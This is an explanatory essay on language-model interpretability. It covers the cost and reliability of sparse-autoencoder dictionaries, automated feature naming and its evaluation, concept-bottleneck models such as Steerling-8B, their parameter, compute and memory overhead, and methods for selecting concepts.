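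One person can do this because training a dictionary of that size takes little computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Each took about 12 hours on one A100 chip and used 500 million tokens. By comparison, Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 A100-hours.

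Very large dictionaries take much more computation to train. Like a named concept in Steerling-8B, each entry needs two lists of numbers, both as long as the model's hidden state, and training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. The length of GPT-4's hidden state is undisclosed, but if it were 4,096 numbers, the dictionary would have 131 billion parameters. Training them all on every token would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, around 40% of the computation for training Steerling-8B. Skipping the entries that are inactive at a given token could reduce the dictionary's total to about a sixth of that, since only the initial scoring has to cover every entry.

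### Naming an entry for a fraction of a cent

At one minute per entry, naming everything in a million-entry dictionary would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. They ran Gemma and Llama models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each dictionary entry was active. For each entry, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write a short description based on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked. One entry was active in "will return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model described it as words for directional movement or change, often indicating a return.

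The excerpts total 1,280 tokens per entry. Paulo and colleagues estimated that naming a million entries this way would cost $200, or $0.0002 each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports costs for three ways of describing entries in a GPT-2 dictionary, which range from $0.00017 to $0.00021 per entry with GPT-4o-mini and from $0.0028 to $0.0035 with the larger GPT-4o.

| Entries to name | At $0.0002 each | At $0.0035 each |
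|---|---|---|
| 33,732 (as many as Steerling-8B's named concepts) | $7 | $118 |
| 1 million | $200 | $3,500 |
| 34 million | $6,800 | $119,000 |

These sums leave out the text that must be searched to find the excerpts. In a dictionary with 131,000 entries for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of entries were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Finding 40 examples of an entry that is active once in every 10 million tokens takes 400 million tokens.

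The choice of excerpts also affects the name. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the excerpts with the strongest activations gives specific descriptions that don't fit weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give descriptions too broad to mean much. Their 32-token excerpts would also be too short to show what an entry tracks over several paragraphs.

### Checking the names

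An older test, called simulation, has a language model read the description and predict how active the entry is at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues propose tests that need less compute. In one, called detection, a model reads the description and decides which of several excerpts activate the entry. The excerpts have to include enough positive cases, because a typical entry is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, and on randomly chosen excerpts a model that always answered "no" would be right more than 99.99% of the time. In another test, the model sees excerpts with particular words marked and decides whether those words activate the entry. This catches descriptions that get the general subject right but not the word.

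Trained dictionaries do well on automatic tests of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues report an average score of 0.90 out of 1. Some names can still be bad when the average is high. *FADE* (2025) examined descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons that scored well on simulation, and found that many of the neurons also responded to things their descriptions left out. Keeping only the 10% with the highest simulation scores barely helped.

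*FADE* uses four measures. Clarity is high if text written to fit the description activates the entry. Responsiveness is high if natural text containing the concept activates the entry more than other text does, and purity is high if little else activates it strongly. Faithfulness is high if raising the entry inside the model makes the concept appear in the output. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, including its individual neurons.

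| Measure | Dictionary, 16,000 entries | Dictionary, 65,000 entries | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The larger dictionary does worse on every measure. *FADE* suggests that the larger dictionary's entries divide concepts more finely, so the exact concept is harder to put into words. A bigger vocabulary therefore adds more names to check and makes each name less reliable. Better naming models help somewhat, with clarity rising from 0.39 for a Llama model of 1 billion parameters to 0.61 for GPT-4o. Increasing the number of excerpts from 5 to 50 only improved clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

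The low faithfulness scores matter more for a generative model. A name can describe when an entry is active but poorly predict what happens when a user turns it up. On Neuronpedia, for example, an entry for Qwen3-32B is described only as "clamping". That could refer to a carpenter's tool, a surgical procedure or a line of code that limits a number, and it doesn't describe the entry's effect on the next word.

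A more careful procedure would try to disprove the first description. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes cases that should and should not activate an entry, including misleading ones, runs them through the model and revises the description. By default it stops after three rounds, or sooner if the description passes its tests. Even if this costs a hundred times as much as writing a single description, a million entries would cost about $20,000 at the lower price.

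### Building the dictionary from words

Parsimonious Concept Engineering (Luo et al., 2024) starts with 40,000 common words, so its concepts already have names. GPT-4 writes about 30 sentences for each word, or 1.2 million in total. The researchers run these sentences through a trained language model and extract one direction per word from its hidden states. The sentences replace labelled data, and the language model needs no retraining.

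To make the model less toxic, for instance, GPT-4 first marks which of the 40,000 concepts are undesirable. As the model generates text, a solver approximates the current hidden state as a weighted sum of a few concepts. The method subtracts the undesirable ones from the hidden state, and the model continues.

Decomposing a hidden state into a sparse combination of concepts avoids a mistake that simpler methods make. Suppose "harm" has direction (1, 0), "medicine" has direction (0.8, 0.6), and a hidden state of (1.6, 1.2) is purely about medicine. Removing the state's component along "harm" leaves (0, 1.2) and damages the medical content. A sparse decomposition represents the state exactly as two units of "medicine" and none of "harm", so removing "harm" changes nothing.

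The method requires less preparation but adds computation during generation. Comparing one hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 40,000 directions takes about 0.33 billion FLOPs, or 2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses to produce a token. However, a solver usually makes this comparison many times, and the method edits several layers. Ten comparisons at each of ten layers would take about twice the model's own computation. A solver that quickly narrows the search to likely candidates uses less.

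Starting from words also determines how detailed the concepts are. "Bank" has one direction, whether the sentences are about rivers or money, and an idea without a common word has no direction.

### Turning discovered concepts into a labelled bottleneck

If the entries in a dictionary have names, their scores could serve directly as a concept bottleneck. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) decided against this for their image classifiers, arguing that a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry does and is hard to verify. Suppose an entry called "curved beak" also responds to a grey background. A classifier that uses its score will also use the background, but label it "curved beak".

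The dictionary serves only to identify which concepts a network has learned. For each entry, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and proposes a name. The researchers then merge near-identical names and collect up to 1,000 images per concept, half of which activate the entry. GPT-4.1 labels each image, in batches of 25, by whether the concept is visible. Finally, the researchers train a new bottleneck layer on these labels while keeping the underlying network frozen.

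Images without a label for a concept don't count towards its loss. Unlike Steerling-8B's concept lists, the labels also record absences.

Naming costs $0.02 per concept and labelling costs $0.14. The table reports accuracies for classifiers in which, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the contributions to a decision.

| Collection | Concepts | Naming | Labelling | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
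|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 278 | $6 | $39 | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | $1 | $10 | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | $53 | $371 | 72.2% | 76.2% |

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so labelling every one for all 2,648 concepts would take 3.4 billion judgements and cost about $480,000 at the same price per judgement. Partial labelling makes the method affordable, but the cost still depends on the size of the vocabulary, so De Santis and colleagues kept their dictionaries to at most four times the length of the hidden state. At $0.16 each, 33,732 concepts would cost about $5,400. That is little for a company training a language model, although 1,000 examples may be too few for a concept that appears in many kinds of text.

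The new layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels well, with an average score of 0.89 on ImageNet, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score doesn't show that the labels are right, since GPT-4.1 also labelled the test images.

Relabelling doesn't prevent leakage either. De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment on birds with random words in place of the concept names. Real concepts were more accurate when decisions used three to five concepts, but with ten or more, the random words were about as accurate. In an earlier method that labels each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it, random words matched the ordinary network's accuracy with an average of 1.5 concepts per decision. A model trained on a label that is positive only for cardinals learns to recognise cardinals, whatever the concept is called. CB-LLM's classifiers may have the same problem, because their label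 correction sets a concept to zero for every text outside its category.

### Naming Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts

Steerling-8B has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which were learned along with the rest of the model. Since a linear output layer follows the bottleneck, a dot product gives the amount by which each concept raises or lowers each token's logit. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists the tokens that each concept raises most and derives a name from them. If those tokens are "colour", "organise" and "centre", the concept is probably British spelling. Guide Labs also found concepts for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken characters.

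Computing these lists takes roughly a second on one A100, because multiplying 100,000 directions by the output vectors of 100,000 tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs.

Guide Labs then compared the unnamed concepts with the named ones. On a coherence score computed from the model's own directions, most named concepts fell between 0.35 and 0.45 and most unnamed ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model given the top tokens and labels rated both groups about equally crisp, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10. Guide Labs concludes that the unnamed concepts are not filler. The ratings are decent evidence that many unnamed concepts promote related words.

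The names are much weaker evidence about when the concepts are active, because nobody compared them with passages that activate the concepts. *FADE* tested the same way of naming on a sparse autoencoder. Of the four methods it compared, descriptions based on output tokens had the highest faithfulness (0.29, versus 0.21 for descriptions based on activating text) but the lowest clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). So a user can probably trust these names more for steering than for explaining why a concept became active. Using activating passages along with the top tokens would improve the names, and describing 100,000 concepts from passages would cost $350, at $0.0035 each.

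### Whether dictionaries find stable concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) challenges the assumption that a model's hidden states have one right set of concepts to find. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and could split many entries further. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a dictionary can be incomplete at one size and have divisible entries at another, no size gives the true list of concepts.

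The entries an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random start, and found that just 30% of the entries were shared. A company that names the entries of one autoencoder can't assume that the names will carry over when it trains another.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right concepts in artificial data where those concepts are known. They generated hidden states of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the autoencoders to learn and activate the correct numbers of entries. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions,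 nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, which always keeps exactly the $k$ strongest scores, found 43%, and it found 99.9% when all directions were equally common. The artificial data were also more crowded than the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B, with one active concept for every five dimensions rather than one for every 7 to 29.

They then compared ordinary dictionaries for real language models with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values.

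| Test | Trained dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic test of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single entries match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on the tests, because a dictionary can score 0.87 for its descriptions without having learned much about the model's own concepts. A trained dictionary's score of 0.90 is therefore weaker evidence that it has learned those concepts than it seems.

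But training can still change a partly random direction substantially. In the version that matched the trained dictionary on descriptions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The experiment shows that the usual tests don't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

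A defender can also reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Two maps may divide a city into different districts and both help people find their way. Leask and colleagues themselves suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Choosing by task is fine for exploring a model, but it is a problem for anyone who wants "medicine" to mean the same thing in next year's version.

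Madsen and colleagues go further and argue that explanations made after training are unreliable because nothing in training tied the model's computation to them. An entry may help rebuild a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts avoid this problem, since the model computes its output from them. But the ambiguity remains, because these concepts also form without labels, and another training run might well divide the same information differently.

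### Whether neurons make the dictionary unnecessary

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the single variables inside a layer, seemed unreadable. Many appeared to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view, which he had helped to establish, was mostly wrong.

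The best-known puzzling neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He argues that most other puzzling neurons started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%.

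These figures are much higher than the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain in 2023, but they measure something different, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the older figure counts the neurons (5,203 out of 307,000) for which a short description by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activation. The new figure counts neurons for which an investigator with better tools can identify one main job, and Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. In the closest comparison, which uses the same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty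 is over what counts as one meaning.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still seem to mix meanings. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

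Some independent evidence supports using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *FADE* also found that descriptions of neurons had higher clarity than those of dictionary entries. However, raising a single neuron's activation almost never made the described concept appear. Faithfulness was 0.01, compared with about 0.17 for the smaller dictionary. That test used a model with 2 billion parameters, and Cammarata expects neurons in larger models to be narrower and easier to recognise. Still, the low faithfulness fits Nanda's other objection, that understanding neurons one at a time may not show what they do together.

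If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip training a dictionary and avoid the errors it makes in rebuilding hidden states. Naming would still cost about as much. Qwen3-32B has around 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so describing them all would cost between $660 and $11,500 at the prices above. Neurons also don't form a bottleneck, because they are spread over 64 layers and each layer passes information to the next without going through a list of named variables. An engineer who wants a variable for veterinary medicine would have to find a neuron for it, if the model has one, or work out which combination of neurons represents it.

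## Parameters, computation and sparse activation

A concept bottleneck has to store its concepts and compute with them. In Steerling-8B, this takes about 4% of the parameters and 3% of the training computation, which is small for 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. These percentages would no longer be low if the vocabulary were much larger.

### The size of the layer

Each named concept in Steerling-8B has a direction and a detector, the list of numbers whose dot product with the hidden state gives the concept's score. Both are as long as the hidden state, so $n$ named concepts in a model with a hidden state of length $d$ need

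$$2dn$$

parameters. For the toy model with two concepts and a hidden state of two numbers, that is 8. For Steerling-8B, with $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 33{,}732$, it is 276 million.

Using one list for both purposes would halve the storage, but the detectors would be worse. In the earlier example, "harm" has direction (1, 0) and "medicine" has (0.8, 0.6). If "harm" used its own direction as a detector, a purely medical hidden state of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8 for harm. With the separate detector (1, −1.33), that state scores 0, while a hidden state of (1, 0) still scores 1.

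Steerling-8B also has 101,196 unnamed concepts. With the same design, they would need another 829 million parameters, and the whole layer would make up about 12% of the model. Madsen and colleagues avoided this by compressing the lists for the unnamed concepts.

| Part of the layer | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | $2dn$ | 276 million |
| Unnamed concepts, uncompressed | $2dm$ | 829 million |
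| Unnamed concepts, compressed | $2r(m+d)$ | 54 million |
| Whole layer as built | $2dn + 2r(m+d)$ | 330 million |

Here $m$ is the number of unnamed concepts and $r$ sets the strength of the compression.

### Compressing the unnamed concepts

With low-rank factorisation, the model stores a small set of $r$ basic directions that all the concepts share, plus $r$ weights for each concept, instead of a full direction for every concept. Suppose there are two basic directions, (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). A concept with weights 3 and 2 then has the direction 3(1, 0, 2, 0) + 2(0, 1, 0, −1) = (3, 2, 6, −2). Storing 10,000 concepts this way takes 20,008 numbers instead of 40,000.

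Steerling-8B uses 256 basic directions. The full table of unnamed directions would have $101{,}196 \times 4{,}096$ entries, or 414 million. The compressed version has $256 \times (101{,}196 + 4{,}096)$, or 27 million, about 15 times fewer. The detectors shrink by the same factor.

The drawback is that every unnamed direction is a mixture of the same 256 directions, so the sum of the unnamed concepts can vary in only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, however many concepts there are. The residual contains whatever neither the named nor the unnamed concepts capture.

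Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of compression in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Predictions were equally good with the full and compressed tables. Concept contribution, the share of the logits' total size that comes from named and unnamed concepts, fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. They consider this a minor drawback, but it doubles the part of the output that no concept accounts for, from 10% to 20%. At Steerling-8B's size, each uncompressed table would add about 390 million parameters, or 5% of the model. Someone who mainly wants explanations might gladly accept that increase. A compromise may also be possible, since Madsen and colleagues compared only a rank of 256 with no compression. A rank of 1,024 would take 108 million parameters per table, about a quarter of the full size.

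In the same test model, using five unnamed concepts for every named one instead of three improved neither the predictions nor the measures of interpretability. The compression may be part of the reason, because the additional concepts had to share the same 256 basic directions and couldn't represent anything outside them. The experiment didn't include ratios below three, so even 101,196 unnamed concepts may be more than the model needs.

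### Whether the overhead vanishes with scale

Madsen and colleagues argue that the layer's share of the model shrinks rapidly as models grow. For a fixed vocabulary, the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the model grows with the square of that length, multiplied by the number of layers. Their test models clearly show this pattern.

| Model without the concept layer | Length of hidden state | Concept layer | Share of total |
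|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 320 | 74 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 768 | 104 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 1,280 | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 3,840 | 313 million | 5% |
| about 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4,096 | 330 million | 4% |

The overhead is serious for small models. A model of 400 million parameters, which might run on a phone, would grow by a third. The projected share for the largest models is below 1%, and the formula supports this. In a model with 70 billion parameters and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, the layer would have about 610 million parameters, or 0.9% of the total.

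The projection assumes that a model with 70 billion parameters would still have 33,732 named concepts. But larger models contain information about more subjects, and covering rare subjects is the main reason to have a large vocabulary. A million named concepts in a model as wide as Steerling-8B would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they would need 16.4 billion, about a fifth of the total.

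The number of concepts can still grow in proportion to the length of the hidden state multiplied by the number of layers without raising the concept layer's share of parameters. Steerling-8B has 32 layers. If the larger model has 80, this product is five times as high, so the model could have about 170,000 named concepts and still devote only 4% of its parameters to the layer. Under the Zipf's law assumptions used earlier, that would raise the share of concept occurrences covered from 76% to 88%. The claim that overhead vanishes is therefore true only of a fixed vocabulary, since the share at best stays constant when the vocabulary grows with the model.

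Compressing the named concepts to rank 256 as well would make a million of them practical, because they would need 514 million parameters instead of 8.2 billion. But their directions would interfere with one another more, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in 256 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096. The named part of the logits would also have a rank of at most 256, and Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot found that predictions suffer when the rank is below about 1,000. The residual could make up for the lost predictive quality, but the named concepts would then explain less of the output.

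### Training computation

Training Steerling-8B takes roughly this many FLOPs per token, according to the formula that Madsen and colleagues use:

$$\underbrace{6P + 12LdN}_{\text{rest of the model}} + \underbrace{12dn}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{6(2dr + rm)}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters outside the concept layer, $L$ the number of layers and $N$ the length of a training sequence in tokens. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The term $12LdN$ is for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on other tokens.

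With 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the rest of the model takes about 54.4 billion FLOPs per token. Named concepts add 1.66 billion and unnamed ones 0.17 billion, so the concept layer accounts for 3.2% of the total. Multiplying the total by 1.35 trillion training tokens gives $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which matches the developers' figure for the whole model.

The concept layer takes about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs over the full training run, similar to the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ used to label the training text with the small annotator. A second model can reuse the labels but has to train its own concept layer.

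By the same formula, a million named concepts would add 49 billion FLOPs per token and nearly double the training computation. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the formula counts every named concept's direction even though the model adds only the strongest ones to the hidden state.

### Memory

The concept layer's parameters take up little memory when the model runs. Guide Labs' software package page, *Steerling*, lists a memory requirement of about 18 gigabytes, which a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card can meet. At two bytes per parameter, the concept layer accounts for 0.66 gigabytes of this. A million named concepts would raise the requirement to about 34 gigabytes, too much for that card.

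Concept scores can take more memory than the parameters that produce them. Steerling-8B has 134,928 concepts in all, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens has 553 million scores. Storing them at two bytes each would take 1.1 gigabytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the hidden states from which the model computes them. Each pretraining step covered 1,280 sequences on 320 chips, or four sequences per chip. A chip that processed all four together would need 4.4 gigabytes for one copy of the scores, and training usually needs further copies to calculate the parameter updates.

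A table of concept scores this large is awkward but not unusual. An ordinary language model with the same 100,281-token vocabulary produces 0.8 gigabytes of logits for a sequence of this length, so engineers already know how to handle such tables. One solution, which Steerling-8B's software supports, is to score a few thousand concepts at a time and keep a running list of the strongest, so that the full table is never held in memory.

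Sparse activation saves less during training. The concept loss penalises the model for activating absent concepts, so it needs the activations of all 33,732 named concepts, including those that are not selected. The software can discard these activations and recompute them when needed, which saves memory but takes more computation. The loss does not need activations for the unnamed concepts, which account for three quarters of the scores, because they have no labels.

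Generation needs far less memory for scores because the model works on 64 tokens at a time. All the scores for a 64-token block take 17 megabytes.

### What sparse activation saves

Steerling-8B uses a top-k rule for sparse activation, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring concepts at each position. In pretraining, Madsen and colleagues kept the top 16 named concepts and set no limit on the unnamed ones, so as many as 101,196 unnamed concepts could contribute to a prediction. In the later training stages, they raised the limit on named concepts to 32 and limited unnamed concepts to 128.

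Dropping a concept doesn't remove its information from the model, because the residual contains whatever the remaining concepts don't reproduce. In the earlier "goal" example, "law" contributed −0.2 to the logit and the residual contributed 1.0. If top-k drops "law", the residual contributes 0.8 and the total is still 7.0. A lower $k$ makes an explanation shorter but can leave more of the logit unexplained.

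The clearest benefit is to the reader, who has at most 160 contributions to examine per token instead of 134,928. A 500-token reply can still have 80,000 contributions, although the same concepts will recur many times. Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a chunk and rank the totals, so a reader can start with the few largest.

The computational saving is smaller, because the model still has to score every concept. The table counts the multiplications needed for one token.

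| Step | Using all concepts | Using 32 named and 128 unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Score the named concepts | 138 million | 138 million |
| Score the unnamed concepts | 27 million | 27 million |
| Add up the named directions | 138 million | 0.13 million |
| Add up the unnamed directions | 27 million | 1.1 million |
| Total | 330 million | 166 million |

Top-k reduces the work of adding up the named directions to about a thousandth of what it was, but the layer's total work only falls by half because scoring takes as much work as before. Scoring accounts for 99% of what remains, so lowering $k$ further would make almost no difference. The rest of the model needs about 8 billion multiplications per token, so top-k reduces the layer's overhead from about 4% to 2%.

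Sparse autoencoders can save more computation during training than a layer of labelled concepts can, because efficient software skips the entries that are inactive at a given token. In a labelled layer, the concept loss pushes down the scores of absent concepts, so their detectors still need updating. Software can skip only the directions of those concepts, so training the layer still takes about half of the full computation.

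Training on a sample of the absent concepts can reduce this. For a chunk with eight labels, the procedure could score those eight and 1,000 others chosen at random, counting each of the others about 34 times to represent the ones left out. Language models with very large word vocabularies have used similar methods. But a random sample would rarely include the concepts most in need of correction, such as "rugby" for a passage about football.

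### Finding the strongest concepts without scoring them all

With a million or more concepts, scoring would take a large share of the model's computation. At Steerling-8B's width, scoring two million named concepts takes as many multiplications as the rest of the model. With product keys, a model can find the highest scores while computing only a small fraction of them.

The method arranges the concepts in a square grid. Each row and each column has its own detector, half as long as the hidden state, and a concept's score is its row's score plus its column's score. Suppose the rows score 5, 3 and 1 and the columns 4, 1 and 0. The best two of the nine concepts must be in the best two rows and the best two columns, so the method only has to compare four combinations. These score 9, 6, 7 and 4, so the best two concepts are those scoring 9 and 7. For a million concepts, the grid has 1,000 rows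 and 1,000 columns, and the scoring takes 4.1 million multiplications instead of 4.1 billion.

Two language-model designs from 2024, PEER and Monet, use this idea with hundreds of thousands of tiny subnetworks or more. Neither design fixes the subnetworks' meanings in advance, so training can arrange related subnetworks to suit the grid.

Named concepts fit the grid less well. Suppose "football" and "tennis" share a row, "parliament" and "law" share the row below, and "football" and "parliament" share a column. The scores for "football" and "law" then always have the same sum as those for "tennis" and "parliament". If "football" and "law" each score 5 on a passage about a footballer's lawsuit, "tennis" and "parliament" must also total 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or more, although the passage mentions neither.

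A two-stage search would avoid these false detections. The grid would first produce a shortlist of perhaps 1,000 concepts, and full-length detectors would then score only those. For a million concepts, this takes about 8 million multiplications, plus the work of compiling the shortlist. It saves computation but not storage, because every concept still needs its full detector. It can also miss a concept that the grid ranks too low, and a missing concept is hard for a user to notice.

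Another option is approximate search, which groups similar lists of numbers in advance and compares a query only with the closest groups. Madsen and colleagues already use this to find chunks of training text that resemble an output. Their index covers about 11 billion chunks and compresses each chunk's list of numbers from 4,096 bytes to 64. In 1,000 trial searches for indexed chunks, the right one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. Finding relevant concepts would be harder, because a hidden state has no exact match among the detectors. The detectors also change throughout training, so the index would need frequent rebuilding.

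Neither method would help Steerling-8B much, because scoring takes only 2% of the computation for generating text. Chips are also very efficient at the single large multiplication that full scoring requires, so a search that jumps around in memory might be slower in practice. The methods would be worth testing for vocabularies of several hundred thousand concepts, where scoring would take 10% or more of the computation.

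### How fast the model generates text

Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. In the procedure that Madsen and colleagues use for benchmarks, the model starts with 64 blanks, fills in the one it predicts with the highest confidence and runs again, so a full block takes 64 runs. Each run processes the whole block, so generating a token takes far more computation than in a model that writes from left to right. This multiplies the computation for both the concept layer and the rest of the model, so the layer's share stays about the same.

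Morishige (2026) measured the model's actual speeds in an outside test, reported in *Can You See What's Inside?*, which ran in March on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia.

| Tokens generated | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 s | 3.0 |
| 100 | 44.6 s | 2.2 |
| 154 | 101.1 s | 1.5 |

This is very slow for a model of its size. Morishige mainly blames unoptimised attention software and adds that the computer's chip was not officially supported. The falling speed suggests that the software was also reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token. The software could avoid this by storing and reusing results from finished blocks, which the model's design allows.

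The test didn't include a version without the concept layer, so it doesn't show directly how much time the layer takes, but a rough estimate suggests very little. The computer can read about 273 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the layer's 0.66 gigabytes takes about 2.4 milliseconds, while generating a token took at least 340 milliseconds. Inefficient software could make the layer slower, but it would have to be extremely inefficient to explain most of that time. Steering with three concepts at once added only about 0.3 seconds.

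Guide Labs published a post on inference for this kind of model in October 2026, and software improvements since March may have made these timings obsolete.

### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Top-k selects from the whole vocabulary at every position. For classifiers, *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead discards most of the vocabulary permanently, so the discarded concepts don't have to be scored again.

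The method starts with a trained network, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for it and an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, that uses the same network. It then builds a second classifier that uses only concepts from the dictionary, adding them one at a time. Each round begins by finding the examples on which the two classifiers disagree most. The method looks for parts of these images or texts that affect the teacher's output but not yet the concept classifier's, and shortlists dictionary entries that are active there. It then adds the entry that best accounts for the remaining disagreement to the vocabulary.

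The method scores each entry by multiplying its activations by the remaining errors, adding the products and dividing by the Euclidean length of the activation vector. Suppose the concept classifier's score for "cardinal" is too low by 2, 0 and 1 on three photographs. An entry for crests with activations (1, 0, 1) scores $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$, and an entry for branches with activations (1, 1, 1) scores $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. The branch entry scores lower because it is also active on the second photograph, where there is no error to correct.

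Across six image collections, the final vocabularies averaged 145 concepts, and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. On five of the six, they had 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier used when given the whole dictionary. Replacing the selection method with random choice increased the average to 231 concepts and the accuracy gap to 2.1 points.

Checking twenty examples per concept would take one person about a day for a vocabulary of 145 concepts, compared with a year for Steerling-8B's named vocabulary.

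The second part of the method varies the number of concepts from one input to the next. During training, the classifier receives only the first few concepts in the order they were discovered. The number is chosen at random each time, so the classifier learns to make reasonable predictions from any number of concepts. When classifying a new image, it adds concepts in that order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence and three for a boxer dog. A harder photograph of a polar bear required five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

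Stammer and colleagues also tested two text collections, one of news articles and one of sentences from medical abstracts. For each, they used two teachers, a trained classifier and a language model not trained for the task.

| Task and teacher | Concepts: full dictionary / selected | Accuracy: full dictionary / selected |
|---|---|---|
| News, trained teacher | 31,477 / 94 | 90.4% / 90.4% |
| Medical sentences, trained teacher | 25,893 / 100 | 73.6% / 76.0% |
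| News, untrained teacher | 9,710 / 30 | 88.3% / 70.5% |
| Medical sentences, untrained teacher | 7,853 / 23 | 70.9% / 43.8% |

About a hundred concepts did as well as tens of thousands when the teacher model was good, but with a poor teacher the method stopped too early and left out concepts that would have made the classifier much more accurate. Because the method keeps the concepts the teacher relies on, it will also reproduce the teacher's flaws, such as recognising a bird by its background.

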